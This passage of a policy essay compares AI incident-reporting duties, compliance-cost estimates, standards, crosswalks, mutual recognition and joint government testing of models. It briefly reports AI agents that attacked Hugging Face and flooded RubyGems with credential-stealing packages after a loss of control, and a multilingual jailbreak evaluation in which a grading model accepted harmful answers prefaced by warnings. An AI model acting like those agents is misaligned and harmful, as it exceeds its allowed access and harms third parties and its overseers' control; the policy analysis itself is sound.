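| EU | Saturday 6 March if this is a serious cybersecurity breach; otherwise Thursday 11 March | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Timeline, harm, people affected, chain of events, the model's role, corrective measures and root cause |
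| California | Tuesday 16 March | Office of Emergency Services | Date, why the incident qualifies, whether it involved internal use, and a short description |
| South Korea | No fixed number of days | Science ministry | Results of the company's risk management and incident response |

If there had been a continuing danger to life, California's SB 53 would have given the developer 24 hours to alert any suitable authority, such as the police, according to the bill's text on Counsel Stack.

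The European reporting duty lasts longest. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) says the Code requires updates every four weeks until the company resolves the incident, then a final report within 60 days. If the developer filed its first report on 6 March and resolved the problem on 12 April, it would have to send an update on 3 April and a final report by 11 June. California makes amended reports optional. The developer would therefore write at least five documents, three of them for the AI Office, and include the incident in its filings in Seoul.

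Most of the facts in those documents would be the same. The European report is the fullest, and the developer could cut it down for California in an afternoon. But New York's deadline comes first, when the developer knows least, so it might have to correct its first report later. It also has to keep its reports consistent, because EU regulators can share what they receive with American counterparts, as LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* points out. California's emergency office can pass reports to the federal government and to appropriate state agencies, but its power to send them to other states is doubtful, so New York cannot rely on receiving California's copy.

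Deciding whether a report is due at all may be the more expensive task. The invented case is easy because somebody died. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, the company reported it to the AI Office, but it could have argued that it did not have to. The AI Act's definition of a serious incident includes harm to property, which, LawAI explains, seems to mean physical objects. The Commission's guidelines and the Code add serious cybersecurity breaches, but neither binds a court. It is also unclear how far the Act covers internal models, and OpenAI had not intended to release the model mainly responsible. The case probably fell within the Act because GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, and OpenAI released that model to the public on 9 July, while the incident was under way.

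In California the lawyers would have had to answer different questions about the same attack, so their analysis for the EU would not have settled what they had to do there. They would have needed to establish whether the internal model had used more than 10²⁶ operations in training, which public information does not settle, and whether the loss of control had injured anyone.

OpenAI made a different choice about an earlier incident, in May 2026, when its agents flooded RubyGems, a public registry of software packages, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. A Commission spokesperson confirmed in Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* that the company had filed no formal report, although the AI Office knew of the incident and was in contact with the company. This kind of uncertainty comes from a vague definition within one law, so recognition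 between regulators would not remove it. LawAI wants both the EU and California to clarify and widen their definitions, which would reduce the legal work per incident but increase the number of reports.

The California Office of Emergency Services must give the legislature its first annual summary of incidents by 1 January 2027, according to its *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. The summary may show how many reports developers file, but the office has no reason to record what those reports cost to write.

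### What the cost estimates measure

The most detailed estimate for general-purpose models is now three years old. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) calculated what it would cost to comply with the European Parliament's version of the AI Act, which was stricter than the alternatives then under negotiation. The Future Society, a non-profit, combined public data, interviews with experts and comparisons with other regulated industries. It counted only work beyond what developers already did:

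- Five extra staff on San Francisco salaries would evaluate the model for three months, or longer if it was larger.
- Outside evaluators would cost between about €101,000 and €410,000.
- Documentation and a quality management system would cost €360,000 for a model of any size.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Investment per model | Compliance cost | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | €61 million | €0.8 million | 1.34% |
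| 10²⁵ | €234 million | €1.0 million | 0.42% |
| About 2 × 10²⁵ (GPT-4) | €457 million | €1.0 million | 0.22% |
| 10²⁶ | €1,993 million | €1.4 million | 0.07% |

The percentages depend heavily on what counts as investment. The Future Society included the full purchase price of chips and other hardware, which made up about 90% of the investment in GPT-4, although a developer can use the same hardware to train later models. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) cites an estimate of $41 million for GPT-4's training run alone. The same compliance work would cost roughly 2.5% of that amount, about eleven times the published share.

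The Future Society also had a position to defend, since it used the result to recommend stricter binding rules than the negotiators were considering. It called its own figures back-of-the-envelope calculations. The estimate predates the final Act and the Code, so it leaves out duties such as reporting incidents on the Code's schedule. It also leaves out the work of answering regulators. The AI Office sent its first formal questions to model developers on 24 August 2026, under the title "Simple request for information". Mätzler, a lawyer and a founder of the firm Prighter, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the requests were less simple than their title suggests.

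Still, the estimate gives a rough upper limit on the paperwork part of divergence cost. Suppose the EU, California, New York and South Korea each required the full €1.4 million of work for a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP, and the developer could reuse none of it. The total would be about €5.7 million, or 0.3% of the investment, and three quarters of that €5.7 million would be divergence cost. Even if the true cost were three times The Future Society's estimate, the total would stay below 1% of the investment.

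Later figures mostly measure other things. In 2024 Germany's Federal Statistical Office estimated that complying with the AI Act would cost roughly $600,000 initially and $100,000 a year afterwards for a high-risk system, according to *How to Comply With the EU's AI Act*. The office has no obvious stake in the answer, but its estimate covers products such as hiring tools, and the Act sets separate duties for the general-purpose models behind them. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) cites up to €400,000 for some systems and models, together with the 17% from 2021. Both figures cover only the EU's law.

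An American estimate is closer to the work of a frontier developer. AEI's *How Much Might AI Legislation Cost in the US*, a version of which also appeared on LessWrong, examined a reporting rule that the US Commerce Department had proposed under President Biden for developers of the largest models. The official estimate was 333 hours in the first year, about eight weeks' work for one person. The analyst prompted three chatbots to act as compliance officers and estimate the hours themselves. ChatGPT estimated 280 hours, Grok 380 and Claude 1,140.

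The American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank that generally favours light regulation, concluded in its essay that officials systematically underestimate costs. The estimates hardly support that. One chatbot's figure was lower than the government's, another's was slightly higher, and only Claude's was far higher. The chatbots' figures are also guesses rather than measurements, since none of the three had done the work. AEI's *The Hidden Price Tag of California's AI Oversight Bill* used the same method and put the cost of a Californian bill on automated decisions at $2 million to $6 million per firm over ten years. That bill did not target frontier developers, and the essay acknowledged that the estimates varied widely.

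Faveri and colleagues cite a figure from APEC, a forum of Pacific economies, suggesting that interoperable frameworks could increase cross-border AI services by 11% to 44% a year. They do not explain how APEC arrived at so wide a range, and an increase in trade is weak evidence about a developer's costs. One of the four authors works for Armilla AI, which sells assessments and insurance for AI systems and could gain from common assessment standards.

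None of these figures isolates the cost of divergence. To measure it, researchers would have to know how many hours a developer spends complying with the rules of its first jurisdiction, and how many more it spends on the second and third. Companies have these records or could keep them, and those that complain about a patchwork of rules would have good reason to publish them.

### Delayed launches and their causes

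Companies that object to divergent rules often worry more about delay than about paperwork. Fritz and Giardini, who run Digital Policy Alert and promote interoperability, argue that some firms will abandon whole markets because the rules are too complicated. Their ProMarket article gives four examples from around 2024: Meta had delayed its AI tools in the EU, Apple was keeping its AI out of Europe and had removed generative AI apps from its Chinese app store, and OpenAI had left China.

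AI law explains only part of this. Fritz and Giardini attribute Apple's decision on Europe to antitrust rules. They mention only "regulatory concerns" for Meta, but Meta blamed a request from Ireland's data protection authority to delay training on users' posts, so privacy law is the better explanation. The EU's duties for general-purpose models did not begin until August 2025, so at most the companies were anticipating them. Both companies brought their AI products to the EU in the spring of 2025, so they delayed their launches rather than losing the market.

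China's rules on generative AI seem to have led Apple to remove apps from its store there, but tension between the American and Chinese governments is at least as plausible a reason for OpenAI's departure as any AI rule.

A company may postpone a launch because one AI law is demanding, whatever the laws elsewhere require, so even a delay clearly caused by a law is not necessarily due to differences between laws. Those differences do make it easier to postpone, because the company can earn money in other countries while it waits. If every large market had the same demanding rule, the company would have to comply or have almost nowhere to sell. The European delay might then disappear, but people in other countries might have to wait longer.

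There is better evidence that a single law can drive products out of a market. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* cites a working paper which found that the EU's privacy law, the GDPR, led about a third of available apps to leave the Google Play store and reduced the benefit consumers got from the app market by about a third. Many of those apps came from developers far smaller than OpenAI or Google, and a frontier developer has much more to lose by leaving Europe. The clearest forced withdrawal of frontier models in 2026, Anthropic's in June, was caused by American export controls, not differing AI laws.

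### How strong is the industry's case?

Trade associations opposed the California and New York bills in 2025 mainly because they expected the bills to slow development. Kiowa County Press' *California, New York could become first states to enact laws* quotes Paul Lekas of the Software & Information Industry Association, who called the California bill "overly prescriptive and burdensome" and its reporting requirements vague. NetChoice, whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, lobbied Governor Hochul about the New York bill. CCIA, another technology trade association, warned against measures that would "propel innovation elsewhere". These groups represent companies that would have to comply, and their statements included no measured costs.

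Not all frontier developers agree with them. In August 2026, a month after the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). OpenAI had its reputation to repair, and a stricter law would also bind its competitors, but it probably would not have asked for one if it had found the existing state law ruinous.

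People who favour regulation reply that compliance, at several million euros for documents and evaluations, costs little compared with training. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* puts the cost of training a model with 10²⁶ operations at roughly $100 million in 2023. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* quotes a forecast that the cost of a frontier model would rise from about $1 billion in 2024 to $10 billion in the following generation.

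This addresses the complaint about paperwork but not the one about delay. Suppose a developer expects a new model to earn €2 million a day in Europe. A two-week delay would postpone €28 million in revenue, 20 times The Future Society's estimate of €1.4 million for compliance. The developer might recover some of that later, but it could lose much of it for good because a better model may appear within months. Delay is therefore the industry's strongest argument, but it is also the one with the least data behind it. Developers could help settle it by publishing when a model was technically ready, when they launched it in each country, and which legal step accounted for the difference.

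### Smaller developers and firms that build on models

Legislators have exempted small developers from most of the duties that apply to frontier models, so a start-up that trains a modest model has little reason to compare the deadlines in California and New York. In the EU, it may still have to keep technical documentation and adopt a copyright policy.

Firms that build products on other companies' models are in a worse position. Fortune describes a hiring tool that has to meet California's rules on record-keeping and bias testing, separate impact assessments in Colorado and an independent audit in New York City, with key terms defined differently in each place. Colorado and other states have since narrowed or rolled back their AI legislation, so the example is partly out of date, but the problem remains. These laws regulate uses of AI, and rules on uses differ more than rules on frontier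 models. Many of the firms are also small.

Fixed costs are also harder for a small firm to bear. The German estimate of $600,000 for a high-risk system is 12% of annual revenue for a firm with sales of $5 million, but 0.12% for one with sales of $500 million. If a second jurisdiction required half of that work again, the smaller firm would pay another 6% of its revenue. It might reasonably sell in only one market and leave the other to its larger competitors.

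The Völkerrechtsblog post *When AI Rules Diverge* (2026), by an undergraduate law student, similarly concludes that medium-sized companies are likely to limit where they operate or accept legal risk. The post gives no figures, and its reasoning about fixed costs is more persuasive than its claim that evidence has settled the matter.

AI itself may narrow the gap between large and small firms. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* predicts that AI agents will follow changes in the law, run safety evaluations, file transparency reports and correspond with regulators at much lower cost. If so, learning the rules and duplicating documents will become cheap, even for a firm without a legal department. But an agent cannot guard a data centre, replace the people whom some tests require, or shorten a waiting period set by law. As paperwork gets cheaper, delay will probably make up a larger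 share of what divergent rules cost.

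## Mapping documents, technical standards and recognition of foreign compliance

Governments can reduce some of these costs while keeping different rules. They can at least show developers where the rules overlap. If they trust each other enough, they can accept a developer's compliance with one regulator's requirements as compliance with another's.

| Tool | What goes in | What comes out | Where it stops working |
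|---|---|---|---|
| Crosswalk | Two or more frameworks | A table of matching provisions | No regulator has to accept the match |
| Technical standard | Legal or managerial requirements | Detailed instructions and, for some EU standards, a legal presumption | The EU's current standards don't cover general-purpose models |
| Single company document | One developer's tests and procedures | A text that it can adapt for several regulators | Each regulator still reaches its own judgement |
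| Recognition | Another authority's rules, tests or certificates | Compliance in both places | It needs more trust than AI regulators have so far built |

### Crosswalks

NIST, the American standards institute, has worked with several countries on crosswalks, which are tables that match the provisions of one framework to those of another. These crosswalks start from NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide published in January 2023 that divides risk management into four functions called Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. NIST's *Crosswalk 2*, published in September 2024, compares the framework with Japan's AI Guidelines for Business, which are also voluntary.

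The drafters began with 39 topics from NIST's handbook, such as privacy, human oversight and environmental impact. The handbook already linked each topic to numbered provisions of the American framework. Japan then listed the sections of its own guidelines that dealt with the topic, and a final column recorded similarities and differences. In shortened form, the row on retiring an AI system looks like this:

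| Topic | NIST framework | Japanese guidelines | Differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decommission | Govern 1.7, Manage 2.4 | Appendix 5.A.U-7.i and 5.A.U-7.ii | NIST emphasises mechanisms and responsibilities for retiring systems safely; Japan focuses on informing stakeholders after a service ends |

A company that had used NIST's guidance to write a plan for retiring an AI system could learn from this row that it should also prepare a notice for Japanese customers, without reading the Japanese guidelines in full.

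Few other rows are as useful. For 33 of the 39 topics, the last column contains only "No differences noted", which NIST explains means that nobody identified a major conceptual difference, not that there are none. One of the 33 topics is risk tolerance, where seven American provisions correspond to a single section of a Japanese appendix. Two governments can agree that a company should decide how much risk it will accept and still disagree completely about how much is too much, and a comparison of concepts would not reveal that disagreement.

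Crosswalks with Singapore have even less commentary. The first, by NIST (2023), matches the American framework to AI Verify, a testing framework from Singapore's digital regulator. It spreads one broad American provision, on having risk policies in place, across nine Singaporean headings from transparency to fairness. The second, by NIST (2025), covers generative AI and consists of codes. One row pairs "GV-1.3-002" with "Safety 4.3.1" and "Security 5.12.1", and the reader has to look up all three. It matches 19 American actions to the same Singaporean check, "Accountability 9.10.1", so a company that had passed this check could not assume it had done all 19.

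Governments have nevertheless made large claims for these tables. Singapore's digital ministry (MDDI) announced in *Singapore and the US to Deepen Cooperation In AI* that the 2023 mapping had "achieved" interoperability between the two countries' frameworks. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Explaining the Crosswalk Between Singapore’s AI Verify Testing Framework* describes a more modest purpose, which is to show users how adopting one framework can help them meet the other's criteria. NIST, by contrast, warns on its *Crosswalk Documents* web page that listing a crosswalk does not imply that either text fully covers the other. Both frameworks were voluntary, so the mapping did not relieve anyone of a legal duty.

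### What larger comparisons found

The OECD's *Common guideposts to promote interoperability in AI risk management* (2023) compared risk frameworks on a larger scale and concluded that all of them followed a similar and "sometimes functionally equivalent" process. The OECD divides that process into four steps: define the system and its context, assess the risks, treat them, and govern the whole effort. An earlier presentation of the project, Caira's *OECD.AI work promoting interoperability of AI risk management frameworks* (2023), reported that most of the differences between the frameworks concerned governance.

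Agreement on four such general steps is not very surprising, because almost any sensible way of managing risk would include them. Governance covers who is responsible, who checks the work and who is told about it, and the EU, California and South Korea later passed different rules on these matters.

The OECD has since extended the mapping to binding law. For the first step of its *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, the OECD lists related provisions in 18 laws, standards and guidelines. For the step of identifying risks, it points to the EU's duties for models with systemic risk, three articles of South Korea's AI Basic Act and four of the Hiroshima code's 11 actions. A compliance officer could use the table as an index, but the OECD warns that it "is not an equivalency framework", since the scope and nature of the provisions may vary.

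Even the meaning of "risk" varies. According to the OECD, the EU's AI Act defines it as the probability of harm combined with its severity, while NIST's framework counts good outcomes as well as bad ones. A complete risk register under NIST's approach could therefore include commercial opportunities, which would be irrelevant to a European regulator.

Howell and Ifayemi's study for Partnership on AI compared what eight frameworks, including the AI Act, the Hiroshima code, the Seoul commitments and President Biden's executive order, ask developers of foundation models to document. It found that the frameworks asked for information on similar subjects: the model's design and training data, its capabilities, the tests and their results, and its appropriate uses. They differed on which document should contain the information and who should see it.

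Both the EU and the G7 want developers to document their training data, but only the EU requires a public summary. The EU also requires developers to report serious incidents to the authorities, while the G7 code only recommends keeping a record of incidents.

Howell and Ifayemi found no significant conflict between the eight frameworks, which they explained by noting that most contained too little detail to conflict. They expected inconsistencies to appear as governments added detail. Some of the people they consulted also worried about conflicts with other laws. For instance, a duty to document personal data in a training set could clash with privacy rules that require companies to keep as little of it as possible. Those consulted disagreed about how serious this problem was.

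Dhiman (2026), in *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks*, argues that common crosswalks between NIST's framework, the AI Act and international standards can mislead because they treat unlike things as substitutes. NIST's framework addresses how a company manages risk, while the AI Act regulates particular systems and the companies that supply them. The Act also determines which systems are high-risk largely from a list of uses. A bank might measure the risk of its credit-scoring tool under NIST's framework and find it low, but the tool would still be high-risk under the Act because credit scoring is on the list. Dhiman, a technical programme manager, also proposes an alternative taxonomy. Nobody has yet tested it in a field study, but the criticism of crosswalks does not depend on it.

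A crosswalk saves lawyers time and may prevent some oversights, but a regulator that receives a document prepared for another country can ignore the crosswalk.

### International and European standards

A technical standard contains instructions that a company can follow and an auditor can check. The best-known one for AI is ISO/IEC 42001, which two international standards bodies published in December 2023. It describes a management system in which a company sets policies, assigns responsibilities, assesses its risks, checks whether its measures work and improves them. The standard has 38 controls under nine objectives, according to Dhiman. Accredited bodies can certify a company that meets its requirements. Certificates typically last three years, with an audit each year.

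Microsoft has mapped the final draft of this standard to NIST's framework, and NIST has published the mapping. One row links three of the standard's clauses, on assessing and treating AI risk, to the framework's provision on how much risk management an organisation needs. A company that follows NIST's framework has therefore already done some of the work needed for certification.

The certificate applies to the organisation, not to any one model. As with the Hiroshima code, two developers could both comply and still make opposite decisions about releasing the same model. An auditor would check that each had a process for deciding.

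European regulators do not treat an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate as enough for the AI Act. The European Commission's *General FAQ* on standards explains that the standard's aims and definitions differ from those of the quality management system the Act requires. The EU prefers international standards and can adopt them in full, but here the Commission asked for a new European one. A company with an ISO certificate can reuse many of its procedures in Europe but has to check them against the European requirements.

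The EU gives some of its own standards a legal effect that ISO/IEC 42001 lacks. The Commission first requests a standard from CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations. Their joint committee writes a draft, and national standards bodies comment on it. Once the organisations publish the standard, the Commission checks it against the law and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal.

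After that, authorities must presume that a company following the standard meets the legal requirements it covers, which is called the presumption of conformity. If the Commission had cited a standard on risk management, and a company that makes software for ranking job applicants had followed it, an authority that thought the company's risk management inadequate would have to prove it. Standards are voluntary, so the company could use its own methods instead, but it would then have to persuade the authority that they were good enough.

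The system depends on standards, and they are late. In May 2023 the Commission asked for them by April 2025, and in 2025 it moved the deadline to August 2026, according to a presentation from the Council of the European Union. In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC took the exceptional step of letting a standard skip its formal vote if the public enquiry went well. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that the committee would deal with comments from the enquiry in the next version. This saves time, but companies may have to follow a text with known problems and then adapt to a revision.

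The first standard, EN 18286 on quality management, was ready in July 2026, about 15 months after the original deadline. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) claims that it "changes everything". According to Digital Policy Alert, it took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October, when a Commission decision appeared in the Official Journal. The standard mainly concerns Article 17 of the Act, but the European Commission's request described the presumption of conformity as applying to Articles 9 to 15. Lawyers may therefore argue about how much protection the standard gives by itself.

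Risk management matters more to safety, but its standard was further behind. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) was still a draft open for comment in May.

In the preamble to the Digital Omnibus, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), EU legislators acknowledged that late standards and late national arrangements had produced "a compliance burden that is heavier than expected". This was one reason for postponing the high-risk rules. The standards bodies' work has also raised concerns about transparency, and in November 2026 the EU's Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to improve it, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

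Developers of general-purpose models get little from any of this. The European Commission asked for standards in ten areas, from data quality to cybersecurity, and all ten concern high-risk systems or their providers. The Act also allows harmonised standards for general-purpose models, with the same presumption of conformity, but in May 2026 the Commission described the standards in progress as specific to high-risk systems. For now these developers have the Code of Practice, which doesn't carry that presumption.

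A legislature can also give legal weight to a standard that it did not commission. Colorado's AI Act of 2024 let a company cite its compliance with NIST's framework or ISO/IEC 42001 as part of a defence in court, as Dhiman notes. A company with an ISO certificate could have used the same work in Colorado and with customers in Japan. But Colorado repealed and replaced the law in 2026, before the provision could be tested.

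### One company document for several laws

Even without a common standard, a developer of frontier models can write one document that covers several laws. The Hiroshima report provides a shared format, but no regulator accepts it in place of its own. A frontier safety framework is a better basis for such a document, because the EU's Code and California's SB 53 both require one.

Anthropic took this approach in December 2025, shortly before SB 53 came into force. It published a Frontier Compliance Framework, intended to meet SB 53 and other regulatory requirements. The framework describes how the company assesses and reduces the risks of cyberattacks, of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and of AI sabotage and loss of control. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which it had revised since 2023, remained a separate voluntary policy.

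The EU's Code also covers large-scale manipulation, so a developer that wants one document for the EU and California has to include a section that California does not require. The document gets longer with each new law, and the developer has to recheck it whenever one of the laws changes.

A single document can also create unintended liability. If the developer included a promise about manipulation to satisfy the AI Office, California could argue that the promise was part of the published framework and enforceable there too. A cautious lawyer would move the promise into a European annex or soften its wording.

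Keeping the compliance document apart from the voluntary policy has a similar effect. A company can promise more than the law requires without risking a fine each time it falls short, which may make it more ambitious. But outsiders must work out which promises are legally binding and which the company can drop when it likes. If the two documents come to differ, the stricter one will probably be the voluntary policy, which no regulator enforces.

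A combined document helps a developer avoid telling two regulators different things. It is the most practical of these tools for now because no government has to approve the arrangement. Regulators can still ask for more tests or disagree about the results.

### Recognition in American and European AI law

California's SB 53 is a rare example of a frontier model law that recognizes compliance with another government's rules. The state's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident reporting requirements are substantially equivalent to California's or stricter. A developer can then declare that it will follow the federal rule. As long as it does, California treats it as complying with the state's incident reporting rules, even if the federal rule doesn't require any report to California. A developer that makes this declaration and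 then breaks the federal rule also violates SB 53.

The clause is well designed, because California keeps its power to punish violations and can withdraw the designation, and the word "stricter" prevents a weaker federal rule from replacing the state one. But it covers only incident reports, so a developer would still have to publish its framework and a report on each new model. It also covers only federal rules, so a report to the EU's AI Office would not count. Congress has not yet passed a law on frontier models that the state could designate.

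Under the AI Act, the EU can recognise foreign organisations that assess products. In the EU, governments authorise "notified bodies", usually private testing companies, to check certain products before sale. Article 39 lets a body from outside the EU do the same work if its country has an agreement with the EU and the body meets the EU's requirements or ensures an equivalent level of compliance. The preamble encourages the Commission to seek such agreements.

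This would help some makers of medical devices that contain AI and some suppliers of biometric systems. It would not help most other suppliers of high-risk systems, because the Act lets them assess their own products, or developers of general-purpose models, because those models do not go through notified bodies.

### How mutual recognition works for other products

The EU and the United States have had a mutual recognition agreement since 1998. In outline, each side names laboratories that it considers competent to test telecommunications equipment against the other's rules. A manufacturer in Texas can have an American laboratory test a wireless router against European requirements, and European authorities accept the result. The manufacturer avoids a second trip to a laboratory but still has to design the router to meet both sets of rules.

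Regulators take longer to recognize a foreign regulator's own conclusions. The same 1998 agreement was meant to let European and American authorities rely on each other's inspections of medicine factories, but that part had little effect until the two sides revised it in 2017. The US Food and Drug Administration then had to examine the inspectorate of each EU country, and it finished in July 2019. The process took 21 years even though inspectors had been visiting medicine factories for decades and largely agreed on what a clean one looked like.

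No agreement of this kind covers general-purpose AI models, partly because regulators have almost nothing to recognise. The EU's AI Office does not issue a certificate before a model goes on sale, and California receives documents that developers write about themselves. Illinois's independent audits, which begin in 2028, will come closer to something other regulators could recognise. If other jurisdictions agreed on what such an audit should contain, they could start by accepting the auditor's report.

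The EU would also have trouble finding a partner. Most frontier developers are American, but the federal government has no comparable law, and the US Constitution forbids states from making treaties. California could change its statute to accept European reports, and the AI Office could give weight to Californian ones, but the two could not sign a conventional trade agreement. South Korea has a national law and could sign one. But its government has largely deferred fines, so European officials have little evidence of how strictly it will enforce its rules.

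Trust is the other obstacle. In the earlier example, a developer gives Korean officials the biological weapons test that it prepared for the AI Office. Before relying on the European verdict, the officials would need to know several things:

- The evaluators were competent and did not depend on the developer for their conclusions.
- They tried hard to get dangerous help out of the model, because a weak attempt makes any model look safe.
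- They tested the version on sale in South Korea, with the same safeguards and the same access to tools.
- The AI Office would tell Seoul promptly if it changed its mind, and had the legal power to share the confidential evidence.

The third point is harder for AI than for a router. A developer can change a model's safeguards overnight, so a finding from March may not describe the product that people use in June. Recognition would need a rule on which changes require a new test.

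Joint tests by government AI institutes could build some of this confidence. Regulators could also begin with partial recognition, accepting a foreign test as evidence but still deciding for themselves whether the remaining risk was tolerable. The earlier illustration of costs suggests that accepting common work would save a developer much of the duplication, so regulators might not need to go much further.

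### Choosing the weakest regulator

Critics of recognition worry that developers will seek approval from whichever regulator is most lenient and then sell everywhere. Suppose one regulator misses 10% of dangerous flaws and another misses 30%, and their mistakes are unrelated. If both examine every model, only 3% of flaws get past both (0.1 × 0.3). If each accepts the other's approval and all developers choose the laxer regulator, 30% go undetected.

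The French medical device company Poly Implant Prothèse filled breast implants with industrial silicone while it held a certificate from the German testing firm TÜV Rheinland, which it had deceived. The certificate gave it access to the entire EU market, so one assessor's failure exposed women in many countries to the implants. The EU kept mutual recognition between its members, but in 2017 it tightened the supervision of notified bodies such as TÜV Rheinland.

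Supporters can correctly reply that agreements like the one for routers do not let a company choose which country's rules it must meet, because the foreign laboratory applies the importing country's rules. But a company can still look for a lenient laboratory, as the implant case suggests. Assessors have more room for leniency with frontier models than with routers, because the rules are less specific about how to test the models.

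Governments can also require equivalence, as SB 53 does, and refuse to recognise anything weaker. That protects the public only if officials are willing to say that a friendly government's rules are not good enough, which may be awkward during a trade negotiation.

Another answer is that the 3% figure overstates the protection from separate reviews. If both regulators read the same report from the same developer, they will tend to miss the same flaws, and the true figure could be close to 10%. A second review of the same documents therefore gives much less protection than a second independent test. Governments could recognise each other's documents at fairly little risk, while being much more careful about giving up independent tests.

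A government that recognises foreign assessments can also keep the right to check models itself. If the stricter regulator re-examined one model in five, flaws would go undetected in about 25% of cases instead of 30%. Because this direct gain is small, spot checks would have to work mainly by making developers and lax assessors fear exposure. But only a dozen or so developers make frontier models, so a well-staffed regulator could examine every major release.

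European aviation regulators have used this right. They had relied heavily on American certification of the Boeing 737 MAX before two crashes killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. They then carried out their own review and cleared the aircraft in January 2021, two months after the Americans. They could conduct that review because they still had engineers who understood the aircraft. A government that accepts foreign findings on AI models would have to keep paying its own experts, even in years when it hardly needs them.

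## Joint testing by government AI institutes

A regulator can't use the results of a foreign safety test, even as evidence, unless its staff understand what the score means. Reading the report is often not enough, because evaluators make many small choices that raise or lower a model's score. Since late 2024, government AI institutes have run tests together, largely to find out which of these choices matter.

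### Why one model gets several scores

Suppose institutes in London and Seoul test whether the same model can break into a practice computer, and each attempt has a one-in-five chance of success. If London allows one attempt per task, it will report a success rate of about 20%. If Seoul allows ten independent attempts and counts the task as solved if any of them succeeds, it will report about 89% (1 − 0.8¹⁰). Both results are correct, but a regulator who saw only the percentages might think the institutes had tested different models.

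Scores can also change with the language, the wording of the prompt, the tools an agent can use and the "temperature", a setting for how random the model's output is. Human grading is slow and expensive, so evaluators often have a second language model mark the answers, and this model may give higher scores than a person would.

EvalEval, a research coalition that collects test results, found that 78% of the published results in its collection omit at least one setting, most often the limit on output length. It could compare 2,761 groups of results across different setups, and the scores diverged in 475 of them (17%). *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* proposes that outside auditors take the measurements instead of AI companies. That would help with conflicts of interest, but two auditors could still use different methods.

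### The institutes' network

Institutes from Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States founded the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, as it was then called, in November 2024. China is not a member. In the mission statement, the members "plan to work towards" common best practices, with joint tests and shared results "as appropriate". The European Commission described a more ambitious aim, "complementary testing among network members". This probably means dividing up the work so that one institute could rely on a test another had run.

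The members have different powers. The EU's AI Office can fine developers, while the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the American member, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), test models by agreement. In May 2026 CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test models before release, according to Signal and Syntax's *NIST expands CAISI agreements for pre-deployment frontier AI testing*. Developers that voluntarily give an institute access may object if it passes the results to a regulator that can fine them.

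The network had a difficult first year. Slides by Korea AISI, the South Korean institute, list the change of government in Washington and the renaming of the British institute, which replaced "Safety" with "Security". According to the slides, the network also had no settled chair from the Paris summit in February 2025 until July. The American institute dropped "Safety" from its name in June 2025.

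In December 2025 the network also changed its name, becoming the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain took over as coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the change to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development, and CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science* describes it as a change of mandate as well as name. The network originally worked on AI-generated content, testing, and assessing the risks of advanced systems. Of these, only testing fits the new name well. Governments can agree on how to measure a model without agreeing on what would make it too dangerous, so the narrower mandate was probably easier for all of them to accept.

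The institutes' joint work remained political. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) presents American participation as a way to promote practices that "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence".

### Three joint exercises

| | Pilot | Multilingual exercise | Agent exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | October and November 2024 | February 2025 | Results in July 2025 |
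| Institutes | United States, United Kingdom, Singapore | Singapore (lead), Australia, Canada, EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, United Kingdom | The same nine, led by Singapore and the United Kingdom |
| Models | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 (27B) | Not named |
| Languages | 14 in one of three benchmarks | 10 | 9 for fraud and data leaks |
| Tasks | School mathematics, reading comprehension, general knowledge | Up to 699 prompts per language on five kinds of harm | 156 tasks per language on fraud and data leaks; two sets of hacking tasks |

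For the pilot, the three institutes chose benchmarks on which good models already scored close to the maximum, because they wanted to practise testing together rather than learn about the model. Their experts met weekly and, according to NIST, wrote down choices such as setting the temperature to zero. Korea AISI's slides list the need to align methods among the results.

In the multilingual exercise, Singapore's institute gave two models prompts about privacy, intellectual property, violent crime and non-violent crime, along with jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) report in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* that human reviewers found 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable on average, and 73.7% of the other's. In every language, both models scored within about 10 to 15 percentage points of their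 English results. Jailbreaks drew unacceptable answers most often. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one of the models responded acceptably to only about half of them.

A third model graded the same answers, and in six of the ten languages it disagreed with the human reviewers more than 5% of the time. In Japanese the rate was 18.9%, larger than the 11-point gap between the two models' averages, so changing the grader could affect a score as much as changing the model. The most common disagreement was over answers that opened with a warning and then gave the harmful information, which the grader accepted.

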